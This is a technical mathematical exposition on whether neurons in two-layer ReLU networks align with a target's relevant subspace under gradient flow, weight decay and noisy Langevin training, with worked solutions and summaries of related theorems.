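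This selection requires the neurons to turn. If they could only grow and shrink, the product of the positive and negative densities at each angle would stay at its initial value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $P\,n$ could then never fall below ¼, the value it kept in the earlier estimate with evenly spread mass. Together with $P-n\to\alpha$, this bound would prevent the negative mass from vanishing. For $d_H=1$, it would stay above about 0.12.

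The outcome would be worse if the two densities settled at every angle, because a perfect fit would then force each to return to its initial value away from $H$. A perfect fit requires the densities to be equal there, and their product is fixed. The negative mass would first fall, because $G_0$ is positive at every angle, and then return to ½. In Hajjar and Chizat's simulation, the negative mass also fell and then slowly rose, although the neurons could turn. For the conjecture to hold, turning would have to reverse this rise, which is a reason for caution.

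Turning could eliminate $\zeta$, the part that the positive and negative distributions have in common, by separating the signs. Suppose the loss vanishes with bounded masses, and in the limit all the positive mass lies within 30 degrees of $H$ and all the negative mass within 30 degrees of $H^\perp$. Then the two distributions do not overlap, so $\zeta=0$. The histograms of angles in the simulation do show the signs separating, which is indirect evidence that the negative mass eventually vanishes. Negative mass could survive at $H^\perp$ only if an equal positive mass ended up there too.

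That could happen if the late attraction between the signs brought enough positive neurons to $H^\perp$ to cancel the leftover negative mass. A proof has to show that the negative mass decays before this happens.

The uniqueness argument simplifies the task in one respect, because it removes the need for a separate proof that the positive neurons turn into $H$. If both the loss and the negative mass tend to zero, then $P$ tends to $\alpha$, and the only possible limit for the positive distribution is $\alpha\,\delta_0$.

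The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. The 2026 work by Chizat and colleagues, which shares an author with the paper that posed the conjecture, does not resolve the case with both signs.

### Why less symmetric targets leave more freedom

Determining the net measure required the symmetry of $\|x_H\|$ under $x\mapsto-x$. Without it, opposite directions can carry different net masses. Any net measure is the sum of an even part, which is unchanged when every direction is reversed, and an odd part, which changes sign. A perfect fit still determines the even part, through the cosine transform. The odd part affects the output only through the term $\tfrac12\int u\cdot x\,d\nu(u)$, so a perfect fit determines only the odd part's average vector $\int u\,d\nu(u)$.

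Six neurons in the plane are enough to show the difference. They have equal masses and alternating signs, and their directions are spaced 60 degrees apart, starting from the $x_1$ axis. Each positive neuron has a negative neuron opposite it, and each such pair outputs the same multiple of $u\cdot x$, where $u$ is the direction of its positive neuron. The directions of the three positive neurons are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so the six neurons output zero on every input, although no two of them share a direction.

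The target $\max(0,x_1)$ depends only on $x_1$ but isn't symmetric under $x\mapsto-x$. Adding this arrangement to a perfect fit of that target leaves the fit perfect, and the arrangement also has the target's symmetry under $x_2\mapsto-x_2$. But four of the six neurons now contribute net mass at 60 degrees to $H$. So a vanishing loss with bounded masses would not force even the net measure onto $H$ for this target, though it would for $\|x_H\|$.

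## A linear target, where the predictor learns the subspace but the neurons do not align

The equations of motion have an explicit solution for the linear target $x_1$, but nobody has solved them for the target $\|x_H\|$. With the linear target, the network's output depends only on $x_1$ throughout training and the error decays to zero exponentially fast, but the neurons stop well short of the $x_1$ axis.

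### Why the predictor stays linear

A function is odd if $f^*(-x)=-f^*(x)$, as $x_1$ and $x_1^3$ are. For such a target, the symmetry result for targets that change sign gives every neuron $(a,b)$ a partner $(-a,-b)$. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the two together output $a\,(b\cdot x)$. The whole network therefore computes

$$f_t(x)=w(t)\cdot x,\qquad w(t)=\frac12\int a\,b\,d\mu_t(a,b).$$

Hajjar and Chizat show that no network of this kind can fit an odd target better than the best linear function. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) prove in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that linear functions are the only odd functions a two-layer ReLU network without biases can express, whatever the input distribution. They also show that when the target is odd and the inputs are symmetric, such networks train exactly like networks without the ReLU, except at half the speed.

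Hajjar and Chizat prove that, under the squared loss, the predictor converges exponentially to the best linear fit. $Q(w)$ denotes the loss of the linear function $w\cdot x$. The proof has three steps.

The first is to differentiate $w(t)$, which gives

$$\dot w=-H(t)\,\nabla Q(w),\qquad H(t)=\frac14\Big(\int bb^\top d\mu_t+\int a^2\,d\mu_t\,I\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. So $w$ moves downhill on an ordinary least-squares problem, at a speed that depends on the current weights.

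The second step shows that this speed factor cannot approach zero. The smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ is at least a quarter of the average of $a^2$. Because $|a|=\|b\|$, the length of $w$ is at most half that average. If the average approached zero, $w$ would too, and the loss would return to near its starting value. This cannot happen, because the loss falls at the start and never rises afterwards.

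In the third step, let $\eta>0$ be a lower bound on the eigenvalues of $H(t)$ from some time $t_0$ on, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, which is $1/d$ for inputs uniform on the sphere. Since $Q$ is strongly convex, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks after $t_0$ by at least a factor of $e$ every $1/(2\eta\lambda_{\min})$ units of time.

The best linear fit to the target can be poor. For $x_1^3$ it is $\tfrac{3}{d+2}x_1$, or about $0.09\,x_1$ in 30 dimensions. For $x_1x_2x_3$ it is zero, so the network starts at the optimum and no neuron moves. In both cases the output depends only on $x_H$, so the predictor has learned $H$ in the weak sense even though it hasn't learned the target.

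### What the neurons do

The theorem is about $w$, an average over all neurons. The solution below for individual neurons is derived from Hajjar and Chizat's equations but is not in their paper. It assumes infinite width and their initialization, with $a=\pm1$ and $b$ uniform on the unit sphere.

Let the target be $\beta x_1$ with slope $\beta>0$. The residual $R_t$ is odd, so $R_t(x)\,x$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, and exactly one of these two inputs activates a given neuron. The indicator in the equations of motion therefore just halves the average:

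$$\dot a=\tfrac12\,b\cdot\mathbb E[R_t(x)\,x],\qquad \dot b=\tfrac12\,a\,\mathbb E[R_t(x)\,x].$$

By symmetry, $w(t)$ points along the $x_1$ axis, so the residual is $r_tx_1$, where $r_t$ is the part of the slope that the network still has to learn. Since $\mathbb E[x_1^2]=1/d$, the equations reduce to

$$\dot a=\frac{r_t}{2d}\,b_1,\qquad \dot b_1=\frac{r_t}{2d}\,a,\qquad \dot b_\perp=0,$$

where $b_\perp$ is the part of $b$ orthogonal to $H$. It never changes. Training can turn a neuron towards the $x_1$ axis only by making $b_1$ larger.

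The common factor $r_t/(2d)$ disappears if we measure time by $s=\int_0^t r_\tau/(2d)\,d\tau$. Writing a prime for the derivative with respect to $s$, the equations become $a'=b_1$ and $b_1'=a$, with the solution

$$a(s)=a(0)\cosh s+b_1(0)\sinh s,\qquad b_1(s)=b_1(0)\cosh s+a(0)\sinh s.$$

At initialization, $a^2$ averages 1, $b_1^2$ averages $1/d$, and the product $ab_1$ averages zero. Averaging over the neurons gives the slope that the network has learned,

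$$w_1(s)=\frac{d+1}{4d}\sinh 2s.$$

Training stops when this equals $\beta$, at the value $s=A$ for which

$$\sinh 2A=\frac{4\beta d}{d+1}.$$

So $s$ covers only a finite range, although actual training time is infinite. For $\beta=1$ and $d=30$, $A\approx1.03$.

Consider a neuron that starts orthogonal to $H$, with $b_1=0$ and $\|b_\perp\|=1$. It ends with $|b_1|=\sinh A\approx1.22$ and the same $b_\perp$, so its final angle to $H$ is $\arctan(1/1.22)$, about 39 degrees. For other neurons, let $\phi$ be the angle between a positive neuron and the positive $x_1$ axis. The solution gives

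$$\tan\frac{\phi(s)}2=e^{-s}\tan\frac{\phi(0)}2,$$

and negative neurons turn towards the opposite direction in the same way. About two-thirds of the positive neurons end between 33 and 46 degrees from the axis. Weighted by mass, the average of $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle to $H$, falls from 97 percent to 38 percent.

The loss still goes to zero. The part of the slope that remains to be learned obeys

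$$\dot r_t=-\frac{d+1}{4d^2}\cosh(2s)\,r_t,$$

so the loss falls at a rate of at least $(d+1)/(2d^2)$ from the start. In 30 dimensions it eventually halves about every 10 units of time. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, derive an explicit rate for general wide linear networks, which in this case gives the same lower bound. They also prove that the second-moment matrix of the neurons' weights keeps its rank in the limit. It has full rank at the start here, which rules out alignment with any smaller subspace.

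The fit is exact because the misaligned parts cancel. Each pair of partner neurons computes a linear function, and the neurons are spread evenly around the $x_1$ axis, so only the $x_1$ parts remain when these functions are added.

A network with a single linear neuron, which computes $a\,(b\cdot x)$, can fit the target only if $b$ points along the target's axis, because there are no other neurons to cancel an off-axis component. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve this one-neuron case exactly in *Get rich quick* and find that the neuron aligns from almost every starting point.

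### Smaller initial weights give closer alignment

Since $b_\perp$ stays fixed, it matters less if it starts small. Multiply all initial weights by $\kappa$. Each weight in the solution is then $\kappa$ times as large at a given $s$, and the learned slope is $\kappa^2$ times as large. The stopping condition becomes

$$\sinh 2A=\frac{4\beta d}{\kappa^2(d+1)}.$$

For $\kappa=0.1$, the right-hand side is 100 times larger, and $A$ rises to about 3.33. The neuron that previously ended 39 degrees from $H$ now ends about 4 degrees away. When $\kappa$ is small, its final angle is approximately $\kappa\sqrt{(d+1)/(2\beta d)}$ radians, so halving the initial weights halves the angle. The angle is never zero for positive $\kappa$.

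The table follows this neuron for $\beta=1$ and $d=30$. The last column shows how much of the initial loss remains when the neuron has turned halfway, to 45 degrees.

| Initial scale $\kappa$ | $A$ | Final angle to $H$ | Loss left at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 89° | never reaches 45° |
| 1 | 1.03 | 39° | 7% |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 4.1° | 98.5% |
| 0.01 | 5.63 | 0.4° | over 99.9% |

The first row is close to lazy training. In the last two rows, the neuron turns much of the way before the loss noticeably falls. Turning to 45 degrees takes about 53 units of time at any small scale, whereas the time to fit the target grows like $\log(1/\kappa)$. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proves the same separation of timescales for large linear networks with many outputs. In experiments that started with very small weights, Tsikouras and colleagues also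 saw the neurons align before the network fitted its linear target.

Alignment also depends on the relative sizes of the two layers' initial weights. Suppose the output weights start at $\pm2$ and the input weight vectors at length ½, so that every neuron still has mass 1. The same equations then give a final angle of 29 degrees from $H$, instead of 39, for the neuron that starts orthogonal to it. With the sizes swapped, the angle is 61 degrees. Large output weights make the input weights move faster, and the same movement turns a short vector through a larger angle. In experiments by Kunin and colleagues with ReLU networks in the plane, the neurons likewise aligned with the target's directions when the output weights started larger, but showed no alignment when the input weights started larger.

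### Two changes that make the neurons align

The neurons stop turning because the residual vanishes too soon. Two changes to the training objective keep them turning.

One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight at a rate $\lambda$. The equations become

$$\dot a=\frac{r_t}{2d}\,b_1-\lambda a,\qquad \dot b_1=\frac{r_t}{2d}\,a-\lambda b_1,\qquad \dot b_\perp=-\lambda b_\perp.$$

The orthogonal part is now $e^{-\lambda t}b_\perp(0)$. As long as $\lambda<\beta/(2d)$, the network settles where $r_t=2d\lambda$, and the push from the residual then exactly offsets the decay along $x_1$. Nothing offsets the decay of $b_\perp$, so it shrinks relative to $b_1$, and each neuron's angle to $H$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. The decay also leaves a permanent error. For $d=30$, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the learned slope is 0.94 instead of 1, and the angle takes 1,000 units of time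 to shrink by a factor of $e$.

The other change is to train a classifier with the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the correct output grows. If the labels are the sign of $x_1$, the problem is still odd and the same calculation applies, with the derivative of the logistic loss in place of the residual. That derivative never vanishes, so $s$ grows without limit and almost every neuron aligns. But the derivative shrinks as the output grows, so alignment is slow, and for large $t$ the angle falls only like $t^{-1/4}$. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove a related result for linear networks of any depth on linearly separable data. Each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches rank one, so the input weights in the first layer become parallel to a single direction.

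### Alignment requires slow convergence

The obstacle to alignment in the linear case applies to every target. It involves the integral, over all of training, of the largest residual on the sphere, $\max_x|R_t(x)|$. For the linear target this integral is $2dA$, which is about 62 for $\beta=1$, $d=30$ and the standard initialization.

Suppose the integral is finite, and take two positive neurons whose directions differ by a small angle $\gamma$. They respond to almost the same inputs. Only a fraction $\gamma/\pi$ of the sphere activates one and not the other. Their velocities can therefore differ by at most

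$$C_d\,\gamma\,\max_x|R_t(x)|,$$

where $C_d$ depends only on the dimension. Over the whole of training, the angle between them can shrink at most by the factor

$$\exp\Big(-C_d\int_0^\infty\max_x|R_t(x)|\,dt\Big),$$

which is positive. Two neurons of the same sign that start in different directions therefore end in different directions. Each neuron also travels only a finite distance, so its direction has a limit. The map from starting to final directions is continuous, invertible and covers the whole sphere.

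Similarly, a neuron's mass changes at a relative rate of at most a constant times the largest residual, so over all time it is multiplied by a positive, finite factor. Chizat and colleagues, in their work on smooth targets, also describe the flow as a map that moves directions and a factor that rescales mass. Since the mass starts with a uniform density over the sphere, the limiting distributions of positive and negative mass both have densities that are nonzero everywhere.

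A distribution concentrated on $H$ has no density over the sphere, so neurons cannot align if the largest residual has a finite integral. This argument assumes inputs uniform on the sphere, $|a|=\|b\|$, an initial density over all directions, and no weight decay. A density can still be sharply peaked around $H$, as it is for the linear target with $\kappa=0.01$.

An infinite integral does not guarantee alignment. With the target $x_1^3$, the network can fit only the linear part, so the residual never vanishes and the integral is infinite. But the remaining residual exerts no force on any neuron. In 30 dimensions, a neuron that starts orthogonal to $H$ stops 80 degrees away from it.

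For the target $\|x_H\|$, the integral of the largest residual must be infinite, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it were finite, the loss would go to zero, since it never rises, and the net measure left at the end would have a density. But the net measure of a perfect fit to $\|x_H\|$ lies entirely on $H$ and so has no density.

This limits how fast the loss can fall. If the root-mean-square error had a finite integral over training time, the masses would stay bounded, and the residual could not change abruptly between nearby inputs. A large error at one input would then imply substantial errors nearby, so the largest residual would be at most a constant times the root-mean-square error to the power $2/(d+1)$. If the loss fell exponentially, the largest residual would too, and its integral would be finite. Training on $\|x_H\|$ therefore cannot converge exponentially, unlike training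 on $x_1$. The loss also cannot stay below a constant times $t^{-p}$ for any $p>d+1$.

The conjecture needs convergence to be slow for another reason. Exponential convergence would leave some negative mass forever. The argument above rules out exponential convergence, but not intermediate rates. In the plane, a loss that fell like $t^{-2.5}$ would satisfy the bound, but the root-mean-square error would fall like $t^{-1.25}$, which has a finite integral, so some negative mass would survive and the conjecture would be false. In 30 dimensions the range of such rates is much wider, because the bound excludes only powers above 31, while any power above 2 would contradict the conjecture.

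## How weight decay and noise change the outcome

Weight decay keeps the residual from vanishing, because the weights would shrink to zero if the residual stopped counteracting the decay. The neurons therefore keep changing direction, and several proofs of alignment rely on this effect. Other proofs use training steps with added random noise, which makes convergence easier to prove but the alignment only approximate.

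### How decay removes misaligned mass

With weight decay at rate $\lambda$, the equations for a neuron's mass and angle become

$$\dot c=2\big(\varepsilon G_t(\theta)-\lambda\big)c,\qquad \dot\theta=\varepsilon\,G_t'(\theta).$$

Weight decay shrinks all components of a neuron by the same factor, so it doesn't turn the neuron directly. But with decay, a neuron loses mass wherever $\varepsilon G_t(\theta)$ is below $\lambda$, and this changes the residual, which determines how neurons turn.

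For the target $|x_1|$ in the plane, suppose that all the positive mass $P$ lies on $H$ and no negative mass is left. If $\lambda<\tfrac14$, the mass settles where $G(0)=(2-P)/8$ equals $\lambda$, so $P=2-8\lambda$ and the residual stays at $4\lambda|x_1|$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the positive mass is 1.92 instead of 2, and the loss stays at 0.16 percent of its initial value.

This small residual is enough to remove the remaining misaligned mass. A positive neuron at a small angle $\theta$ to $H$ turns towards $H$ at speed $\lambda\theta$, so its angle shrinks exponentially. At $H^\perp$, a positive neuron loses mass at rate $0.73\lambda$ and a negative one at rate $3.27\lambda$. Without weight decay, negative mass at $H^\perp$ fell only as $6.7/t$.

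Decay also counteracts the late attraction between the signs. If a small negative mass $n$ remains at $H^\perp$, a positive neuron near $H$ now moves according to

$$\dot\theta=\Big(\frac{n}{2\pi}-\lambda\Big)\theta.$$

Without decay, the neuron drifts away from $H$ as long as any negative mass remains, but with decay it turns back once $n$ falls below $2\pi\lambda$, which is 0.063 for $\lambda=0.01$. The aligned state is therefore stable under small disturbances, as expected from a penalty that favours the fit with the least mass. But this calculation starts near the aligned state, so it can't show that a network with neurons in every direction will reach that state.

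### A theorem about the first layer

*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) proves that the input weights do reach $H$ in one setting with weight decay. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target can be almost any function of $x_H$, with or without noise. Stochastic gradient descent uses a new example at each step and trains only the input weights. The output weights, which are of order $1/m$, and the biases, which are $+1$ or $-1$, keep their random starting values. The theorem holds for any width above a modest minimum.

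The proof uses a property of Gaussian inputs called Stein's lemma. For a suitable function $F$,

$$\mathbb E[x\,F(x)]=\mathbb E[\nabla F(x)].$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's input weights has the form on the left, where $F$ is the product of the neuron's output weight, the slope of its activation, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Taking the gradient of $F$ produces three kinds of vector: the gradient of the target, which lies in $H$; the gradient of the network's output, which is a combination of all the neurons' input weight vectors; and the neuron's own input weight vector.

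Now keep only the components outside $H$. The target's contribution disappears. Let $B_\perp$ be the matrix whose rows are the parts of the input weight vectors orthogonal to $H$. In continuous time, it follows

$$\dot B_\perp=-(M_t+\lambda I)\,B_\perp,$$

where $M_t$ is an $m\times m$ matrix that depends on the current weights. The gradient can only recombine irrelevant components that the neurons already have. If every eigenvalue of $M_t+\lambda I$ is at least some $\gamma>0$, these components shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma t}$.

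The idle pair of neurons along $x_2$ from the first example shows why weight decay is needed. Their orthogonal parts are equal, and $M_t$ maps this arrangement to zero, so the pair shrinks only if $\lambda > 0$, initially at rate $\lambda$.

$M_t$ can also have negative eigenvalues, which make irrelevant components grow, so a little decay may not be enough. Write $\lambda=\tilde\lambda/m$, which matches the size of the gradient for one neuron. For ReLU, the theorem requires $\tilde\lambda$ to be at least $\gamma+0.97$. For smooth activations with squared loss, it must be at least $\gamma+1+\mathbb E|y|$, where $y$ is the target value, including any noise. After $N$ steps with a suitable decreasing step size, the root-mean-square length of the orthogonal parts is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

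$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac dN}.$$

Halving this length takes four times as many examples. The bound doesn't depend on the width of the network.

The ReLU version requires a loss with bounded slope, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This excludes squared loss. The proof also relies on the biases, because the problematic part of $M_t$ comes from inputs at the kink of the ReLU. For a neuron with input weights of length $s$ and bias $\pm1$, the probability density of landing on the kink is $e^{-1/(2s^2)}/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which never exceeds 0.242. Without a bias, the density is $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. The proof therefore does not carry over directly to Hajjar and Chizat's networks, which have no biases.

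The theorem is also limited because it bounds the length of a neuron's orthogonal part, not the neuron's angle to the relevant directions. If decay shrank the whole neuron to zero, the orthogonal part would vanish too, but the network would have learned nothing. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that too much decay leads to underfitting. They prove that a useful part of the neuron survives for single-index targets that only rise or only fall along the relevant direction. This result assumes that every neuron starts with the same weights and that the output weights are fitted after the first layer is trained. It does not cover the target $|x_1|$, which falls and then rises.

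In an accompanying experiment with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, the neurons converged to the relevant axis with weight decay but not without it. The target was the hyperbolic tangent of one coordinate. This function is odd, like the linear target, and for the linear target neurons stop short of the axis even in the exact solution. The failure without decay is therefore weak evidence about the target $\|x_H\|$, which is even.

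This theorem covers only half of the conjecture, the part about directions. Because it assumes fixed output weights, it doesn't establish whether negative neurons lose their mass when both layers are trained jointly. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open joint training, small amounts of weight decay, and non-Gaussian inputs.

### A target with several separate directions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, come closer to the conjecture. They use squared loss, start with weights of ordinary size, and don't train the layers in turn. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is

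$$f^*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^r\sigma(x_j),$$

so $H$ is the span of the first $r$ coordinate axes and $d_H=r$. The activation $\sigma$ is even, either the absolute value or a smooth function that satisfies some technical conditions. With the absolute value, the target is $|x_1|+\dots+|x_r|$. For $r=1$ it equals $\|x_H\|$. For larger $r$ it differs from $\|x_H\|$ because it singles out individual axes within $H$.

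For the absolute value, the network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|b_i\|\,|b_i\cdot x|.$$

Each term equals two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights $b_i$ and $-b_i$ and the same positive output weight $\|b_i\|$. The layers are therefore always balanced, and no neuron has a negative output weight. This removes the main difficulty of the conjecture. There is no negative mass to cancel positive mass, so because the net measure is unique, every perfect fit must put all its mass on the $r$ axes. Alignment then follows if the loss goes to zero while the mass stays bounded.

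Zhou and colleagues split the loss using Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal to one another under Gaussian inputs. Let $u_i$ be the direction of $b_i$, and define the mass of a neuron here as $\|b_i\|^2$. The loss is

$$L=\frac12\sum_{k}\hat\sigma_k^2\,\|S_k-S_k^*\|^2,\qquad S_k=\frac1m\sum_i\|b_i\|^2\,u_i^{\otimes k},$$

where $\hat\sigma_k$ is the degree-$k$ Hermite coefficient of the activation and $S_k^*=\sum_{j\le r}e_j^{\otimes k}$ is the value needed to fit the target. $S_0$ is the average mass per neuron, which must reach $r$. $S_2$ is the matrix of second moments and shows how the mass divides among the coordinates. Only the terms of degree 4 and above can distinguish neurons on the individual axes from neurons spread over $H$.

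The network learns these parts in order. The table gives each part's share of the target's mean square for the absolute value with $r=20$, where $\hat\sigma_0^2=2/\pi$ and $\hat\sigma_2^2=1/\pi$.

| Part of the target | Share of mean square | Time to learn it, up to logarithms | What happens to the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97.2% | $1/r$ | All grow, with little change of direction |
| Degree 2 | 2.4% | $1$ | Mass moves into $H$ |
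| Degree 4 and above | 0.3% | $r$ | Mass concentrates on the $r$ axes |

The input weights start as independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, so each neuron has a mass of about 1. The network's average output is initially far too small, and this error dominates the gradient, so training multiplies all components of a neuron by nearly the same factor. The average mass rises to just below $r$ within a time of order $(\log r)/r$.

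**Finding the subspace.** Once the mean is right, the average mass can barely change. A neuron can gain mass only if others lose it. Let $\beta_1$ be the average of $b_j^2$ over all neurons and relevant coordinates, and $\beta_2$ the same average for the irrelevant ones. To leading order,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}=-4\hat\sigma_2^2(1-\beta_1).$$

At first $\beta_1$ is close to zero, so for the absolute value the ratio falls at a rate of about 1.27 per unit of time. The mass outside $H$ starts out $(d-r)/r$ times the mass inside, and overcoming this factor takes time of order $\log d$. At the end of this stage, at most a fraction of order $1/r$ of any neuron's squared length lies outside $H$.

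This is approximate neuron alignment, although the neurons still point in many directions within $H$. For the target $\|x_H\|$, which has no preferred axes within $H$, this spread would be the final arrangement.

**Finding the axes.** The higher-degree terms now favour neurons that already point close to one of the axes. If $p$ is the squared component of a neuron's direction along its best axis, then $p$ initially grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, so small differences between neurons become large. After a time of order $r/\log m$, at least one neuron has nearly aligned with each axis, while most of the others have hardly turned. The aligned neurons then grow rapidly and the rest lose their mass. The network ends up aligned mainly because a few neurons that started close to an axis replace the others, rather than because every neuron turns to an axis.

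Decay leaves a small permanent error, so the procedure finally switches it off to let the network fit the target exactly.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Zhou and colleagues covers a finite network trained on finitely many examples. If the width is at least $d^3$ and polynomial in $d$, and there are about $d^{3+c}$ examples for a small constant $c$, then with probability at least $1-1/r$ the population loss falls below any $\epsilon>e^{-\log^2r}$ in a time of order $r/\log m$. For the absolute value, the loss can fall below any positive $\epsilon$ in a time of order $r/\epsilon$, given enough further examples. Until the last stage, the decay rate is $\lambda=\lambda_0r$, where $\lambda_0$ is a small constant.

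To handle finite width, the proof compares the network with a much larger one. The larger network contains a copy of each neuron for every way of flipping the signs of the coordinates and permuting the irrelevant ones, so it has exact symmetries that a random finite network has only approximately. The loss of the original network equals the loss of the larger one plus half the mean squared difference between their outputs. Most of the technical work is showing that this difference stays small throughout training.

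The theorem describes a slightly modified gradient flow. For a short time after some neurons have aligned with the axes, the modified flow multiplies the speed of neurons with large weights by $m$. Zhou and colleagues need this change only for the proof, and they list removing it as the most immediate open problem.

The theorem is also purely asymptotic. It assumes that

$$\log^2d<\frac{r}{\log^2r}<r\log^2r<\log^3d.$$

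With natural logarithms, no whole numbers $r$ and $d$ satisfy this until $d$ exceeds about $e^{1{,}600{,}000}$. The evidence for networks of realistic size comes from an experiment that ran unmodified gradient descent with $d=100$, $r=20$, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples. The width and the number of examples were both far below $d^3$, which is a million, but the loss still fell in the predicted order. The total mass settled quickly, then moved into $H$, and finally concentrated on neurons aligned with the axes. The figure's description doesn't specify whether weight decay was on, so we can't tell from this run how much decay contributed.

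### How competition works with and without decay

The same kind of competition occurs when mass moves into $H$ and again when it moves onto the axes. Zhou and colleagues reduce it to two quantities, the favoured mass $p$ and the remaining mass $q$:

$$\dot p=p\big(-\lambda+A(1-p-Bq)+\kappa(1-p)\big),$$

$$\dot q=q\big(-\lambda+A(1-p-Bq)\big).$$

The term with $A$ keeps the total mass near its target and acts on both quantities equally. Only the favoured mass has the extra term $\kappa(1-p)$. Subtracting the two growth rates gives

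$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac qp=-\kappa(1-p).$$

The remaining mass's share therefore shrinks as long as $p$ is below 1. But the advantage disappears as $p$ approaches 1, when little of the remaining mass is left.

In their example with $A=10$, $B=\kappa=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, $q$ vanishes in the limit and $p$ settles where $11(1-p)=0.1$, at about 0.991. Because this limit is 0.009 below 1, the ratio $q/p$ eventually decays exponentially at a rate of 0.009 per unit of time, halving about every 76 units.

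Without decay, $p$ quickly settles where $11(1-p)=10q$. Substituting this into the second equation gives

$$\dot q\approx-\frac{10}{11}q^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx\frac{1.1}{t}.$$

Decay makes little difference at first. If $p$ and $q$ both start at ½, then after 100 units of time $q$ is about 0.011 without decay and 0.007 with it. After 1,000 units it is about 0.001 without decay and about a millionth with it. The drawback is that $p$ stays at 0.991 until decay is switched off.

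The equations for $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ behave the same way. With the absolute value and $d$ much larger than $r$, the share of mass outside $H$ eventually falls at a rate of about $\lambda_0$ with weight decay, and like $1/(1.27\,t)$ without it. So in this simplified model, positive neurons align even without decay, but much more slowly. This supports the part of the conjecture about positive neurons and fits the requirement that plain gradient flow converge slowly if the neurons are to align.

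The support is limited because a real flow has many more than two competing groups and, in Hajjar and Chizat's setting, neurons of both signs. The competition equation does not capture how leftover negative mass draws positive neurons away from $H$.

### Adding noise to the training steps

Mean-field Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with random noise added to every neuron's motion, usually together with weight decay. If $w$ denotes the trained weights of one neuron and $\Phi_t(w)$ its energy given all the other neurons, the neuron follows

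$$dw=-\nabla\Phi_t(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion and $T$, the temperature, sets the strength of the noise. At infinite width, the noise adds a diffusion term $T\Delta\mu_t$ to the continuity equation. The distribution of neurons then follows a Wasserstein gradient flow of the penalized loss plus

$$T\int\mu\log\mu.$$

This extra term is the negative entropy, which is large when the neurons are concentrated in a small region. It makes the objective strictly convex in $\mu$, so there is at most one minimizer.

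The noise also makes it possible to prove convergence instead of assuming it. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) uses a log-Sobolev inequality, which holds with a small constant $C$ when a noisy neuron can spread quickly through the whole energy landscape without crossing high barriers. If the inequality holds throughout training, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2Tt/C}$.

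But the minimizer can never be perfectly aligned. Its density satisfies

$$\mu_*(w)\propto e^{-\Phi_*(w)/T},$$

where $\Phi_*$ is the energy of a neuron when the whole network is at the minimizer. This density is positive in every direction, so some mass always lies outside $H$. Suppose the energy pulls each irrelevant component of a neuron back to zero at rate $k$. Noise then gives each component a variance of $T/k$. With $d=30$ and $d_H=5$ there are 25 such components, so the part of the neuron outside $H$ has a typical length of $5\sqrt{T/k}$. For $k=1$, reducing this length to 0.1 requires a temperature of 0.0004.

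At such low temperatures the convergence guarantee is much weaker, because noise rarely carries a neuron across a barrier and $C$ can grow exponentially as $T$ falls. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the noisy method learns general multi-index targets from a nearly optimal number of examples. This number grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than $d$ when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions. But the amount of computation may grow exponentially with the effective dimension. Their networks have fixed output weights of $+1$ and $-1$ and a smoothed ReLU that levels off for large inputs.

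They also study weights confined to a curved space such as a sphere and find conditions under which the method converges in polynomial time. In high dimensions, the sphere's curvature helps noise spread the neurons quickly, but this can conflict with alignment. For example, suppose a neuron's direction $u$ has energy $-\tfrac k2u_1^2$, which pulls it towards the $x_1$ axis. A standard curvature condition guarantees fast convergence if $k/T<d-2$, where $T$ is the noise temperature. For $d=30$ and $k/T=27$, just inside this range, the average of $u_1^2$ is only about 0.11, so a typical neuron is about 70 degrees from the axis. Lowering $T$ enough to align the neuron would break this condition, which would then no longer guarantee fast convergence.

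Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, study the distribution that noisy training on the sphere eventually reaches. For multi-index targets with Gaussian inputs, they prove that at low temperature this distribution has a separate peak near each hidden direction. With high probability, the average position of the neurons around a peak is close to the true direction. The peaks form even though the entropy term penalizes concentration, and a sharp transition occurs when the temperature is of order one.

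For single-index targets, the neurons concentrate near the hidden direction $u$, or near both $u$ and $-u$ if the lowest informative Hermite degree of the target is even, because the lowest-degree part is then the same for both directions. When the model's link function is correctly specified, the prediction error after training on $N$ examples is of order $d/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

These results describe the final distribution, which low-temperature training can take an extremely long time to reach. Until then, the network may be stuck in a metastable state, an arrangement of neurons that only a rare sequence of random movements can break up. If training stops there, the network may not show the predicted peaks.

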